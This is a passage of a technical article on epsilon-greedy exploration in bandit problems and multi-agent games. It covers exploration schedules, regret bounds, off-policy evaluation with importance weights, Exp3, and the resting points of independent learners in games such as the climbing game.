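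Whether a shrinking rate helps in practice has been less clear. Kuleshov and Precup tested only constant rates because, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* recounts, a 2005 study by Vermorel and Mohri had found no practical advantage in decreasing them. Zhou and colleagues compared a constant rate of 0.1 with an untuned schedule, ε_t = min(1, 1/t), after playing every arm once. Besides the uniform success probabilities, they used a second set that lie closer together, mostly within about 0.1 of one third. Their average regrets over the longest runs were:

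| | Two arms, uniform, 3,200 rounds | Five arms, uniform, 8,000 rounds | Two arms, closer together, 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 112 | 347 | 114 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 56.1 | 275 | 29.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 1/t | 41.9 | 220 | 67.2 |
| UCB1 | 32.6 | 168 | 40.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 7.92 | 30.1 | 13.8 |

The shrinking rate performs better than the constant rate in the first two columns and much worse in the third. This is probably because closer arms reduce the reward lost on each exploratory draw and make the best arm harder to identify. The 1/t schedule produces fewer than nine exploratory rounds in 3,200, which leaves many early ranking errors uncorrected. Auer and colleagues saw the same failure when c was too small. The constant rate even outperforms UCB1 in the third column, so linear regret need not be a serious problem over a few thousand rounds. Thompson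 sampling, which directs its exploration at arms that might still be best, performs far better than both versions of epsilon-greedy in every column.

The waste grows with the number of arms. In *Delightful Exploration*, Osband (2026) ran epsilon-greedy for 1,000 rounds with ε_t = 100/(100 + t), which gives about 240 exploratory rounds. With 1,000 arms, those rounds reach fewer than a quarter of the arms, and many go to arms with little chance of being best. Regret rose with the number of arms for both epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, but it stayed nearly flat for Osband's own rule, which explores an arm only if its expected improvement is large enough to justify the draw.

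Random exploration becomes even less effective when a reward depends on a series of choices. In one of Osband's tests, only one sequence of H two-way choices leads to the reward, and epsilon-greedy needs on the order of 2^H attempts to find it. That is about a thousand for ten choices and a million for twenty.

Osband nevertheless describes epsilon-greedy as the default in large systems. Engineers can keep using an existing policy for all but a fraction ε of decisions, which limits the disruption, and they do not have to model the uncertainty about each option.

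### A schedule that needs no gap

A learner can do without d if it accepts faster-growing regret. By round t, with an exploration rate near ε, each arm has had roughly tε/K random draws. Its estimate is then accurate to within about √(K ln t / (tε)). If a worse arm ranks first, its gap cannot be much larger than this error, so the mistake costs little per round. Exploration costs at most ε per round. The two costs are equal when

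ε_t = (K ln t / t)^(1/3),

and adding them up over T rounds gives regret of order T^(2/3) × (K ln T)^(1/3). *A survey on multi-player bandits* attributes the theorem for this schedule to Slivkins. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) uses the same balancing argument for a firm that tests options on several segments of its visitors.

In the ten-armed example, this rate is still 0.105 at round 100,000 and falls to 0.052 by round one million. Exploration adds about 4,000 to regret in the first 100,000 rounds, more than the 2,700 for a constant rate of 0.1. After one million rounds, it has added about 20,000, compared with 27,000 for the constant rate. The schedule is safer than a constant rate in the very long run, but here it produces much more regret than the 1/n schedule with the correct gap. The lower bound of Li and colleagues implies that, for any fixed set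 of arms, a rate that falls as t^(−1/3) produces regret that actually grows as T^(2/3).

According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), T^(2/3) is also the best achievable growth, up to logarithmic factors, for rules that do not adapt their exploration to what they observe. Explore-then-commit reaches the same order if it explores for about T^(2/3) rounds. Rules of this kind must use the same exploration plan for every problem. With N exploratory rounds, the learner loses an amount proportional to N if the gaps between arms are large. If the gap is only about 1/√N, the learner may still choose the wrong arm and lose about T/√N. These losses balance at N = T^(2/3).

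The logarithmic result for the 1/n schedule does not contradict this, because it covers only problems whose gaps are all at least d. Rules that adapt to the data can do better without knowing the gap. For example, UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Finite and infinite total exploration

Under each of the schedules described so far, the expected number of exploratory rounds grows without limit. With probability 1, each arm then receives infinitely many random draws, and its empirical mean approaches its true mean. If one arm is strictly best, the learner eventually ranks it first and keeps it there. If the exploration rate also tends to zero, so does the average loss per round. Robbins's lists of forced draws had both properties, unlimited exploration and a rate that tends to zero.

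The geometric decay that Douglas and colleagues study is different. With a starting rate of 1 and a factor of 0.99, the learner explores in only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 rounds on average over an infinite run. For ten arms the schedules compare as follows:

| Exploration rate | Exploratory rounds in 100,000 | In a million | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | linear |
| (K ln t / t)^(1/3) | 15,000 | 74,500 | T^(2/3) |
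| min(1, 667/t) | 4,000 | 5,500 | logarithmic if d is no larger than the smallest gap |
| min(1, 1/t) | 12 | 14 | sublinear, without a logarithmic guarantee |
| 0.99^(t−1) | 100 | 100 | linear |

The last two rows show that the amount of exploration in a run of ordinary length can be a poor guide to long-run behavior. The 1/t schedule explores far less than geometric decay in the first million rounds, but only the 1/t schedule is certain to correct a wrong ranking eventually. Under geometric decay, random exploration stops for good after some round, and if the learner underrates the best arm at that point, it may never play that arm again. Faster decay raises this risk. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the learner explores in only ten rounds on average, and with probability 0.36 it never draws the best of ten arms at random.

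If the learner has a probability p of settling permanently on an arm with a gap of 0.3, its regret grows linearly, by 0.3p per round on average, though this slope may be tiny. In the ten-armed example, geometric decay with a factor of 0.99 gives lower regret in the long run than a constant rate of 0.1 if p is below 9 per cent. It gives lower regret than the 1/n schedule only if p is below about 3.5 per cent over 100,000 rounds, or below about 0.5 per cent over a million.

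Zhou and colleagues argue on these grounds that a learner with a limited number of rounds should sometimes accept a small risk of a permanent mistake. Their rule always chooses the arm with the highest score, (successes + α)/(plays + β), and never explores at random. The score treats each arm as if it had already had α successes in β plays. Suitable values of α and β stop the learner from abandoning an arm after a few bad results. Giving these imaginary results more weight (stronger regularization) reduces the linear part of regret exponentially but makes the learner play inferior arms for longer at the start. A version given the number of rounds had the lowest regret of all the usable rules in each of their 24 settings. With five uniform arms and 8,000 rounds, its regret was 23.3, compared with 275 for epsilon-greedy at a constant 0.1.

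## What a guaranteed minimum sampling rate secures

The greedy rule that Zhou and colleagues recommend uses imaginary early successes to make a permanent mistake unlikely. An exploration floor rules out such mistakes because the learner keeps trying every arm. This continued sampling also lets the learner discover that an arm has improved, and it makes the learner's records usable for evaluating other rules.

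### Recovering from a bad start

In the clinic where drug A cures 90 per cent of patients and drug B cures 60 per cent, a greedy rule has a 6 per cent chance of getting stuck on B after the first two patients. It can also get stuck on B later. Both drugs fail their first patients with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The clinic then chooses at random between the drugs, whose averages are both 0, until one cures somebody, and it prescribes that drug forever. Zhou and colleagues show that each drug's chance of being the first to cure somebody is proportional to its success rate, so B is first with probability 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4. This adds 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 to the risk of getting stuck on B, which brings the total to 7.6 per cent.

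With probability 0.54, both first patients recover and both averages start at 1. A greedy learner leaves an arm only when its average drops below the other's, so it settles on the arm whose average would have the higher minimum over an unlimited series of trials. A's failures equal its successes at some point with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which brings its average down to 0.5. B's average stays above 0.5 forever with probability 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3. If both happen, the clinic settles on B, which adds another 0.54 × 1/9 × 1/3 = 0.02 to the probability of that outcome.

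The probabilities of these cases add up to 0.096. A clinic can also settle on B in rarer ways, for instance after both averages have fallen to 0.5, so about one greedy clinic in ten prescribes the worse drug permanently. On average, greedy clinics lose about 0.03 cures per patient, roughly twice the 0.015 lost to permanent exploration at ε = 0.1. A learner that fits a model linking the arms' rewards can fail in the same way. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that, in some problems of this kind, the greedy rule has a constant probability of staying on a "decoy" arm forever.

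With ε = 0.1, the clinic prescribes the drug with the lower average to one patient in 20. Suppose A did not cure its first patient and B cured one. B's average soon settles near 0.6, and two cures would raise A's average from 0 to 2/3, above B's. The clinic needs 40 patients on average to try A twice more, and prescribing B to the others results in about 11 fewer cures than giving them A would. After 100 patients, the chance that A has had at least two exploratory trials is 96 per cent.

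UCB1 and epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that falls as 1/n also return to neglected arms, but at longer and longer intervals, which is efficient when the cure rates never change.

### Noticing that an arm has improved

Suppose A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 30 per cent, until a new formulation raises B's rate to 90 per cent after patient 1,000. The clinic can learn of the improvement only by prescribing B, which a greedy clinic that has settled on A never does. With an exploration rate of 1/t, the clinic randomly draws B in round t with probability 1/(2t), and the expected number of such draws after the change reaches one only at about patient 7,400. With a constant ε = 0.1, the clinic tries the new formulation within 20 patients on average.

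An averaging learner still reacts slowly. By patient 1,000 it has given B to about 50 people and seen 15 cures. After m more patients on B, its estimate is about

(15 + 0.9m) / (50 + m),

which exceeds A's 0.6 only when m is above 50. At one exploratory patient in 20, that takes another 1,000 patients and loses about 285 cures. With these cure rates, the delay is always about as long as the period before the change. If B improves halfway through a run, the clinic prescribes mostly the worse drug for the whole second half, which is how a single change can cause linear regret.

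A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward needs only about seven patients on B, or 140 patients altogether. However, its estimates are noisy, and are typically off by about 0.11 when the cure rates are stable. The update rule determines how many new samples the learner needs, but collecting them takes longer when the floor is lower. At ε = 0.01, the same seven samples would take 1,400 patients.

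Another way to deal with old rewards is to discard them when the data suggest a change. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a statistical test for changes. At regular intervals the procedure plays every arm once, whatever the estimates. When the test finds a change in any arm, the learner discards all its data and starts again. The regular plays are necessary because a good bandit algorithm soon plays inferior arms too rarely to supply the test with enough data. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) calls uniform sampling "crucial" for this reason. If a test needs 20 recent patients on B, collecting them takes about 400 patients at ε = 0.1 and 4,000 at ε = 0.01.

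The best rate depends on how often the arms change. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), designers avoid linear regret by limiting forced exploration to a total of order √(KMT) rounds, where K is the number of arms, M the number of changes and T the number of rounds. This floor is constant within a run but lower in longer runs. For two arms and one change, ignoring constants, it is about 141 rounds in 10,000 (1.4 per cent) but 1,414 in a million (0.14 per cent).

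This calculation requires M, which a learner rarely knows. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) remove the requirement in *Diminishing Exploration* by letting the exploration rate fall over time. In their simulations, existing change-detection algorithms generally had lower regret with this schedule than with uniform exploration at a constant rate.

### Evaluating a rule the learner did not follow

The clinic may also want to know how many patients would have recovered under a different policy (a rule that assigns a drug to each patient). Suppose half the patients are children, and drug B cures 80 per cent of children and 40 per cent of adults, so giving B to everyone would cure 60 per cent. The clinic keeps separate estimates for the two groups and has found A better for adults and B better for children. With ε = 0.1, it gives B to 95 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults.

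Among 1,000 patients, about 475 children and 25 adults receive B, and 380 of the children and 10 of the adults recover. The recovery rate on B is 390/500 = 78 per cent, far above the true 60 per cent, because nearly everyone who received B was a child.

Inverse propensity scoring, also called importance weighting, corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. For a policy π and N logged rounds,

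V(π) = (1/N) × Σ r / p, summed over the rounds in which the learner's choice agrees with π.

Here r is the reward and p is the probability that the learner would choose that arm in that round. Each cured child counts as 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 cures and each cured adult as 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted total is 400 + 200 = 600, so the estimate for giving B to everyone is 0.6. In general, a reward r appears in the sum with probability p and counts as r/p, so its expected contribution is r. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any policy, provided p is never zero for an arm the policy would choose.

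Under epsilon-greedy, p is at least ε/K, so no weight can exceed K/ε. This also limits the variance. One round contributes r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its expected square is r²/p. For the clinic, averaging over the two groups gives a variance per patient of

0.5 × 0.8/0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4/0.05 − 0.6² ≈ 4.06.

The standard error after 1,000 patients, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(4.06/1,000) ≈ 0.064. Most of it comes from the 25 adults. Other exploration rates give:

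| Exploration rate | Largest possible weight, K/ε | Standard error after 1,000 patients | Patients needed for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.029 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.064 | 10,200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.200 | 100,100 |

For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance per round is at most K/ε for any policy, so the standard error is at most √(K/(εN)). Slivkins gives a high-probability bound of the same form, with the smallest choice probability in place of ε/K. He also points out that each logged round can help evaluate every policy that agrees with the choice made in that round. The number of rounds needed to evaluate many policies at once therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of policies.

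Other selection rules can produce logs that are much harder to use. UCB1 chooses each arm deterministically, so its log contains no randomly chosen alternatives. Thompson sampling randomizes, but if it gives an inferior arm a probability of 0.0001, each reward from that arm has a weight of 10,000.

The method also depends on accurate records. If the clinic logged the probability of its greedy choice as 1 − ε = 0.9 instead of 0.95, the estimate would be 0.622 on average, and adding more patients would not remove the error. Slivkins lists other common failures, such as logging the final action instead of the learner's choice when other software overrides that choice. Changing cure rates do not bias the estimate, because it concerns what the policy would have earned during the logged period. The estimate does assume that the rewards would not have reacted to different choices.

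In *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, a study from Netflix and Columbia University, Che, McInerney and colleagues (2025) write that epsilon-greedy is common on recommendation platforms. They report that operators typically set a minimum, such as ε ≥ 0.1, to get enough data for statistical inference or for evaluating other policies. With ten items, that minimum caps the inverse-probability weights at 100. They add that platforms typically train their recommendation models only on the randomly assigned users.

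Their experiments, which were simulations based on film ratings and not tests on a live service, indicate that constant exploration can increase regret. In one setting with ten items and about 5,000 users arriving over ten equal periods, the best of several constant rates had an average regret of 0.127. Exploring only in the first period reduced this to 0.062, but a platform that did so would have no random assignments in its later logs.

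*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that common bandit algorithms with a minimum sampling probability, even one that declines over time, allow valid statistical inference after a study under mild conditions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows how to choose the probabilities to minimize the error of the weighted estimate for a target policy, and also considers how much reward users receive during logging. If the clinic knew in advance that it would evaluate giving B to everyone, it could prescribe B to more adults and skip the random draws that give A to children. A uniform floor is more useful when nobody has yet decided which policies to evaluate.

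### The floor in Exp3

Importance weights also appear inside Exp3, the bandit algorithm whose regret stays sublinear even against an opponent. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. An adversary may assign any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 to each arm. Exp3 gives each arm a weight w, initially 1, and chooses arm a with probability

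p(a) = (1 − γ) × w(a) / Σ w(b) + γ/K, with the sum over all arms b.

The learner then divides the reward it receives by p(a) and multiplies w(a) by exp(γ/K times the result). The other weights stay the same. The term γ/K is the same kind of floor as ε/K, but Exp3 divides the remaining probability among all arms in proportion to their weights, whereas epsilon-greedy gives it all to the leader.

Auer and colleagues added the floor because an arm might pay little at first and a lot later, and a learner that had stopped playing it would never see the improvement. The floor also has a role in their proof. Since p(a) is at least γ/K, an estimated reward is at most K/γ, and one observation can multiply a weight by at most e. With two arms and γ = 0.1, a reward of 1 from an arm at the floor counts as 20 and multiplies its weight by exp(0.05 × 20) = e. Because the exponent never exceeds 1, the proof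 can replace the exponential by a quadratic bound and show that expected regret is at most

(e − 1) × γ × G + (K ln K)/γ,

where G is the total reward of the best single arm. The first term is linear in G if γ is constant. Balancing the two terms makes γ fall as 1/√T and gives a bound of 2.63 × √(TK ln K). For two arms and 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009, the floor is 0.0045, and the bound is about 310. For a million rounds, γ is about 0.0009.

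Gilles Stoltz noted in 2005 that Exp3 does not need the uniform mixing. The version without it uses losses instead of rewards, so a large estimate for a rarely played arm can only reduce that arm's weight. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) cites a bound of √(2TK ln K) on this version's expected regret. The regret in a single run can be much higher because the estimated losses fluctuate widely. Many researchers believed that a regret guarantee for nearly every run required at least about √(KT) uniform draws.

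Neu proved that a learner can have a high-probability regret bound without a guaranteed minimum sampling rate. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, draws arms in proportion to their weights alone. It divides the loss of the chosen arm by p + γ instead of p, where p is the probability of choosing that arm and γ is a small positive constant. If p is 0.001 and γ is 0.01, a loss of 1 counts as about 91 instead of 1,000. The learner therefore underestimates the losses of rarely played arms, which makes it slightly more likely to try them. The constant in front of √(TK ln K) in the high-probability bound is about 2.83, down from the previous best of 5.15. Neu argues that forced uniform draws can badly hurt performance when many arms have high losses.

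A learner without a floor can therefore have low regret against an adversary, but it may not be able to evaluate other policies, because adding γ to the denominator limits the weights without providing new observations. If the clinic stopped giving B to adults, it could not learn from its log how well B works for them, whatever weights it used.

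## How one learner's exploration enters another learner's estimates

When the clinic tries the drug with the lower average, only its own records change. In a game, one learner's random draw also changes the other learners' rewards, which they then average into their estimates.

### Joint probabilities for two learners

With two actions and ε = 0.1, a learner plays its greedy action with probability 0.95. Given their current estimates, two such learners draw independently, so the probabilities multiply:

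| | Learner 2 plays its greedy action | Learner 2 plays its other action |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner 1 plays its greedy action** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| **Learner 1 plays its other action** | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

The greedy profile, in which both learners play their greedy actions, occurs in about nine rounds out of ten. Each learner deviates alone in nearly 5 per cent of rounds, but both deviate together in only one round in 400. If defection is the greedy action for each of two sellers, they will often see the result of one seller cooperating but hardly ever the result of both cooperating.

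The learners' actions are independent only within a round. Over a longer period they can be strongly correlated, because each learner ranks its actions using rewards that the other helped to determine. Banchio and Mantegazza trace cooperation between Q-learners to this correlation, which arises even though the learners explore independently.

### What an estimate measures

Both sellers are independent learners, which Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, define as learners that do not observe the actions of others. A seller's estimate for an action therefore averages over whatever its rival did in the rounds when the seller chose that action. Let q(C) be the share of a seller's cooperative rounds in which the rival also cooperated, and q(D) the share of its defecting rounds in which the rival cooperated.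 With the payoffs 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, an averaging learner's estimates are

cooperation: 0.9 × q(C),

defection: 0.1 + 0.9 × q(D).

If the rival's greedy action never changes, the two shares are equal apart from chance, and the estimate for defection is 0.1 higher than the estimate for cooperation. The estimates approach 0.855 for cooperation and 0.955 for defection if the rival's greedy action is to cooperate, and 0.045 and 0.145 if it is to defect.

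The shares can differ if the rival's greedy action changes over time and the seller mostly cooperates in one period and mostly defects in another. Suppose the rival cooperated in 90 per cent of the rounds in which the seller cooperated, but in only 20 per cent of those in which the seller defected. The estimates are then 0.81 for cooperation and 0.28 for defection, although defecting would have earned 0.1 more than cooperating in every round, given what the rival did. Cooperation ranks first whenever q(C) exceeds q(D) by more than 1/9. The clinic made the same kind of error when it gave drug B mostly to children and then judged it by its raw recovery rate.

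Even when the rival's greedy action stays the same, its exploration makes the seller's rewards vary. A seller that cooperates with a rival whose greedy action is to cooperate receives 0.9 in 95 per cent of rounds and 0 in the rest. When it receives 0, it cannot tell whether the rival was exploring or has changed its ranking. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, add that in many applications the rewards are themselves random. A learner should adapt to a lasting change but ignore a single exploratory move. If it adapts too quickly, its own changing behaviour disturbs the other learner's estimates.

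Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with learners that saw every action and kept a separate estimate for each combination of actions. In a simple game that paid 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, the pair that saw every action coordinated only somewhat faster. These learners still ranked their own actions by expected reward against the partner's past behaviour, which included the partner's exploration.

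### More than two learners

With N learners, the probability that at least one of them is exploring in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Global exploration is Matignon and colleagues' term for the probability that at least one learner makes an exploratory draw. At ε = 0.1, it is 0.19 for two learners and about 0.65 for ten. Some exploratory draws land on the greedy action, so the probability that at least one learner departs from its greedy action is lower. For ten learners with two actions each, it is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

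This can make a good joint outcome look bad. Suppose ten learners each choose between a team task, which pays everyone on it 1 if all ten take part and 0 otherwise, and a safe action that always pays 0.7. If everyone's greedy action is the team task, each learner takes part with probability 0.95, so the other nine all take part with probability 0.95^9 ≈ 0.63. Each learner's estimate for the team task approaches 0.63, which is less than 0.7, so eventually one of them switches to the safe action. Without exploration, nobody would have a reason to switch. At this exploration rate, the largest team that could keep choosing the task has seven learners, since 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74 is above 0.7 and 0.95^7 ≈ 0.698 is just below it.

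### Resting points

As long as no learner's greedy action changes, every learner faces a fixed mixture of the others' actions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) divides the possible combinations of the learners' estimates into finitely many regions, each with fixed action probabilities. Two learners with two actions each have four regions, one for each pair of greedy actions. Within a region, the estimates move towards the expected rewards against the current mixture. If another action has a higher expected reward than some learner's greedy action, the estimates eventually leave the region, and the other learners then face a new mixture.

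A greedy profile is a resting point if each learner's greedy action is a best reply to opponents who keep their exploration floors. Against a single opponent whose greedy action is b, action a earns on average

(1 − ε) × r(a, b) + ε × (average of r(a, ·) over all the opponent's actions),

where r(a, b) is the reward for playing a against b. The greedy action must have the highest value of this expression. The same condition applies to averaging learners and Q-learners, because the discounted term in a Q-learner's target is the same for every action and cannot change the ranking.

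Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, call such a profile an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium. Their definition also covers games in which present actions affect future conditions. In those games, a learner's own later exploration also matters, and a high ε can change which action is best for that learner. Yongacoglu and colleagues use the similar term "ε-equilibrium", where ε is the most that any player could still gain by switching strategies and is unrelated to exploration.

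Defection is strictly dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual defection is the only resting point at any exploration rate. However, a resting point is defined by expected rewards against a fixed mixture, so it does not determine what learners will do. Learners can spend a long time away from a resting point if their estimates combine rewards from different periods, and they can leave one after an unusual run of exploratory moves.

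### Comparison with Selten's trembling hand

In game theory, a related idea goes back to Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). Players with a "trembling hand" occasionally play an action they did not intend. Selten models this with perturbed games, in which every player must give each action at least a small positive probability. A Nash equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of some sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

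Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, so mutual B is a Nash equilibrium. But against an opponent who plays A by mistake one time in twenty, playing A earns 0.05 on average and playing B earns nothing. Mutual B is therefore neither trembling-hand perfect nor a resting point for epsilon-greedy learners, however small ε is.

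A resting point is always an equilibrium of a perturbed game in which every minimum probability is ε/K. But the learner's ε does not shrink to zero, and at a fixed ε a profile can be a resting point without being an equilibrium of the original game. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* explains that Selten's concept requires only that at least one pattern of unlikely errors supports the equilibrium, whereas epsilon-greedy fixes the pattern in advance and makes a disastrous error as likely as a harmless one. Players in a perturbed game can also divide their remaining probability among several actions, while an epsilon-greedy learner without ties must give all of it to one.

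### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how much the size of ε can matter. Both learners always receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without exploration, the game has two Nash equilibria in which each learner sticks to one action: both play a and earn 11, or both play b and earn 7. But at the start of learning, the partner's actions are close to uniformly random. Row's three actions then earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, as Matignon and colleagues calculate, and Column's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both learners therefore rank c first, although neither equilibrium includes it. The best joint outcome requires both to play a, but a has a low average because it earns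 −30 whenever the partner plays b.

Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners followed this path. They used softmax exploration with a falling temperature and began by settling on c. Row then discovered that b earns 6 against c instead of 5. Once Row had switched, Column found that b earns 7 instead of 6, and the pair stayed there. (Claus and Boutilier label the actions differently.)

With epsilon-greedy, each of these steps requires a low enough exploration rate, because a learner that plays b receives −30 whenever its partner explores a. If Column's greedy action is c, Row prefers b to c when

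6 − 11.67ε > 5 − 3.33ε, which means ε < 0.12.

If Row's greedy action is b, Column prefers b to c when

7 − 14.67ε > 6 − 2.33ε, which means ε < 0.081.

Claus and Boutilier saw the problem in general terms and noted that simultaneous exploration may have to become rare before such a step pays.

The outcome with both learners on a is much less sensitive. Action a then earns 11 − 17.33ε for each of them. The best alternative is c, which earns 1.67ε for Row and 3.67ε for Column, so Column is the first to prefer it, at ε = 11/21 ≈ 0.52. Checking every greedy profile in this way gives the following resting points:

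| Exploration rate | Resting points (Row's action, Column's action) |
|---|---|
| below 0.081 | (a, a) and (b, b) |
| 0.081 to 0.12 | (a, a) and (b, c) |
| 0.12 to 0.52 | (a, a) and (c, c) |
| above 0.52 | (c, c) only |

At ε = 0.1, learners that start from near-uniform play should therefore stop halfway, with Row playing b and Column playing c. This is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because Column would earn 7 by switching to b if Row never explored. But Row plays a in one round out of 30, which lowers Column's expected reward for b to 5.53, below the 5.77 for c.

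The best outcome is also a secure resting point at this rate. Action a earns 9.27 when the partner's greedy action is a, and no alternative earns more than 0.37. The learners are still unlikely to find this outcome from (b, c), because both explore a in the same round only once in 900 rounds on average. Row earns an average of −0.63 when it explores a, and Column earns an average of −27.6 when it does.

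These calculations describe learners whose estimates are close to the expected rewards. The estimates of Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 fluctuate much more. Even without discounting, a single reward of −30 lowers an estimate of 5 to 1.5. Row's advantage from playing b at (b, c) is only about 0.17, so Row would often abandon b for a while even though it is the best reply.

Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of independent Q-learners on the climbing game, after tuning the exploration schedule by trial and error. Only 16 per cent of the trials ended with both learners ranking action a first. They also tested the learners on another of Claus and Boutilier's games, where two joint outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and combining actions from the two good outcomes gives −100. Claus and Boutilier had thought that learners would almost certainly settle for 2, because random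 exploration makes the actions leading to 10 look terrible. With a tuned schedule, 97 per cent of the trials reached 10, but Matignon and colleagues found that changing one setting of the schedule could make the learners fail.

Claus and Boutilier also stated a theorem that, in games with identical rewards, learners reach some equilibrium if their exploration tends to zero while they still sample every action infinitely often. They argued for it informally, and Yongacoglu and colleagues later wrote that the 1998 work "stated conjectures". The result would not cover a constant ε, and it does not guarantee the best equilibrium. In the climbing game, a falling ε lets the learners move from (c, c) to (b, b), but it gives them no way to get from (b, b) to (a, a).

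### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher receives 1 if the coins agree, and the mismatcher receives 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability 0.5. Unless its estimates for the two actions tie, an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 plays heads with probability 0.95 or 0.05, so it cannot play the equilibrium strategy.

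None of the four greedy profiles is stable. If both learners have heads as their greedy action, the mismatcher earns 0.95 from tails and 0.05 from heads, so it eventually switches to tails. The matcher then does better with tails and switches too, after which the mismatcher returns to heads. This cycle exists at any ε below 1. The perturbed game with the same floors does have an equilibrium, in which both players choose each side half the time, but the learners have no fixed choice rule that produces it. If both had estimates of exactly 0.5 for both actions and broke ties at random, they would play the equilibrium for one round, but the reward of 0 or 1 would then move an estimate away from 0.5 and end the tie.

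A learner can still come close to an even mixture over time by switching its greedy action often. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) explain how in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*. Suppose a learner's two estimates are both 0.8, while the actions currently earn 0.6 and 0.5 on average. With no discounting, each play lowers the first action's estimate by an amount proportional to 0.2 and the second's by an amount proportional to 0.3. The learner switches as soon as one estimate falls below the other, so the two decline together, and it plays the first action three times for every two plays of the second, or 60 per cent of the time. If the rewards are above the estimates, the tie does not last, because the learner plays the greedy action more and so raises its estimate faster.

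In Wunder and colleagues' model, which uses infinitely small learning steps, this switching slowly brings the learners' average play in matching pennies to the equilibrium of playing each action half the time. Softmax learners do not need to switch. According to *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011), their action probabilities settle at values strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite, positive amount of exploration.

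### The first models of epsilon-greedy learners in games

The first model of these dynamics came from Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ǫ-greedy Exploration*. They replaced the random updates of Q-learners without discounting by their expected values. In each round, the estimate Q for an action changes by

x × α × (E − Q),

where x is the probability that the learner plays the action, α is the learning rate, and E is the action's expected reward against the opponent's current probabilities. The opponent's exploration enters through E, while the learner's own exploration affects x and therefore the speed of the change. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a learner updates its greedy action 19 times as often as the other one.

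One test of the model used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an exploration rate of 0.4. One learner's opponent initially cooperated with probability 0.8, so the learner's estimates moved towards 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for defection and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for cooperation. After about 20 rounds, the opponent came to rank defection above cooperation, and the targets dropped to 1.8 and 0.6. The target for defection stayed above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 because a greedy defector at this exploration rate still cooperates in one round out of five. The model closely followed the median estimates from 5,000 simulated runs, except that the simulated curves bent more gradually.

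The other test was a game like matching pennies, with no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action. The model predicted endless cycles, but the median over 5,000 runs appeared to settle. Individual runs did cycle, and the median hid this, presumably because random exploration put the cycles out of step. Any study that reports only averages over many runs can hide cycles in the same way.

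Wunder and colleagues extended the analysis to all two-player games with two actions each, except those with equal payoffs. The learners always settle if no combination of actions gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does (or more than the worst one, if there are several). If such a combination exists, the learners may never settle.

In one of their examples, a parent can spoil or punish a child, who can behave or misbehave. The only equilibrium is mixed and gives the parent 2/3 and the child 1.5 on average, while spoiling a well-behaved child gives them 1 and 2. The learners' estimates fall towards the equilibrium values until spoiling and behaving are the greedy actions, then rise because both players are doing better. Through exploration, the child finds that misbehaving gives it 3 while the parent is spoiling it. The child starts to misbehave, the parent starts to punish,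 and the cycle begins again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether the learners settle on mutual defection depends on their initial estimates, and those that never settle get more than mutual defection would give them.

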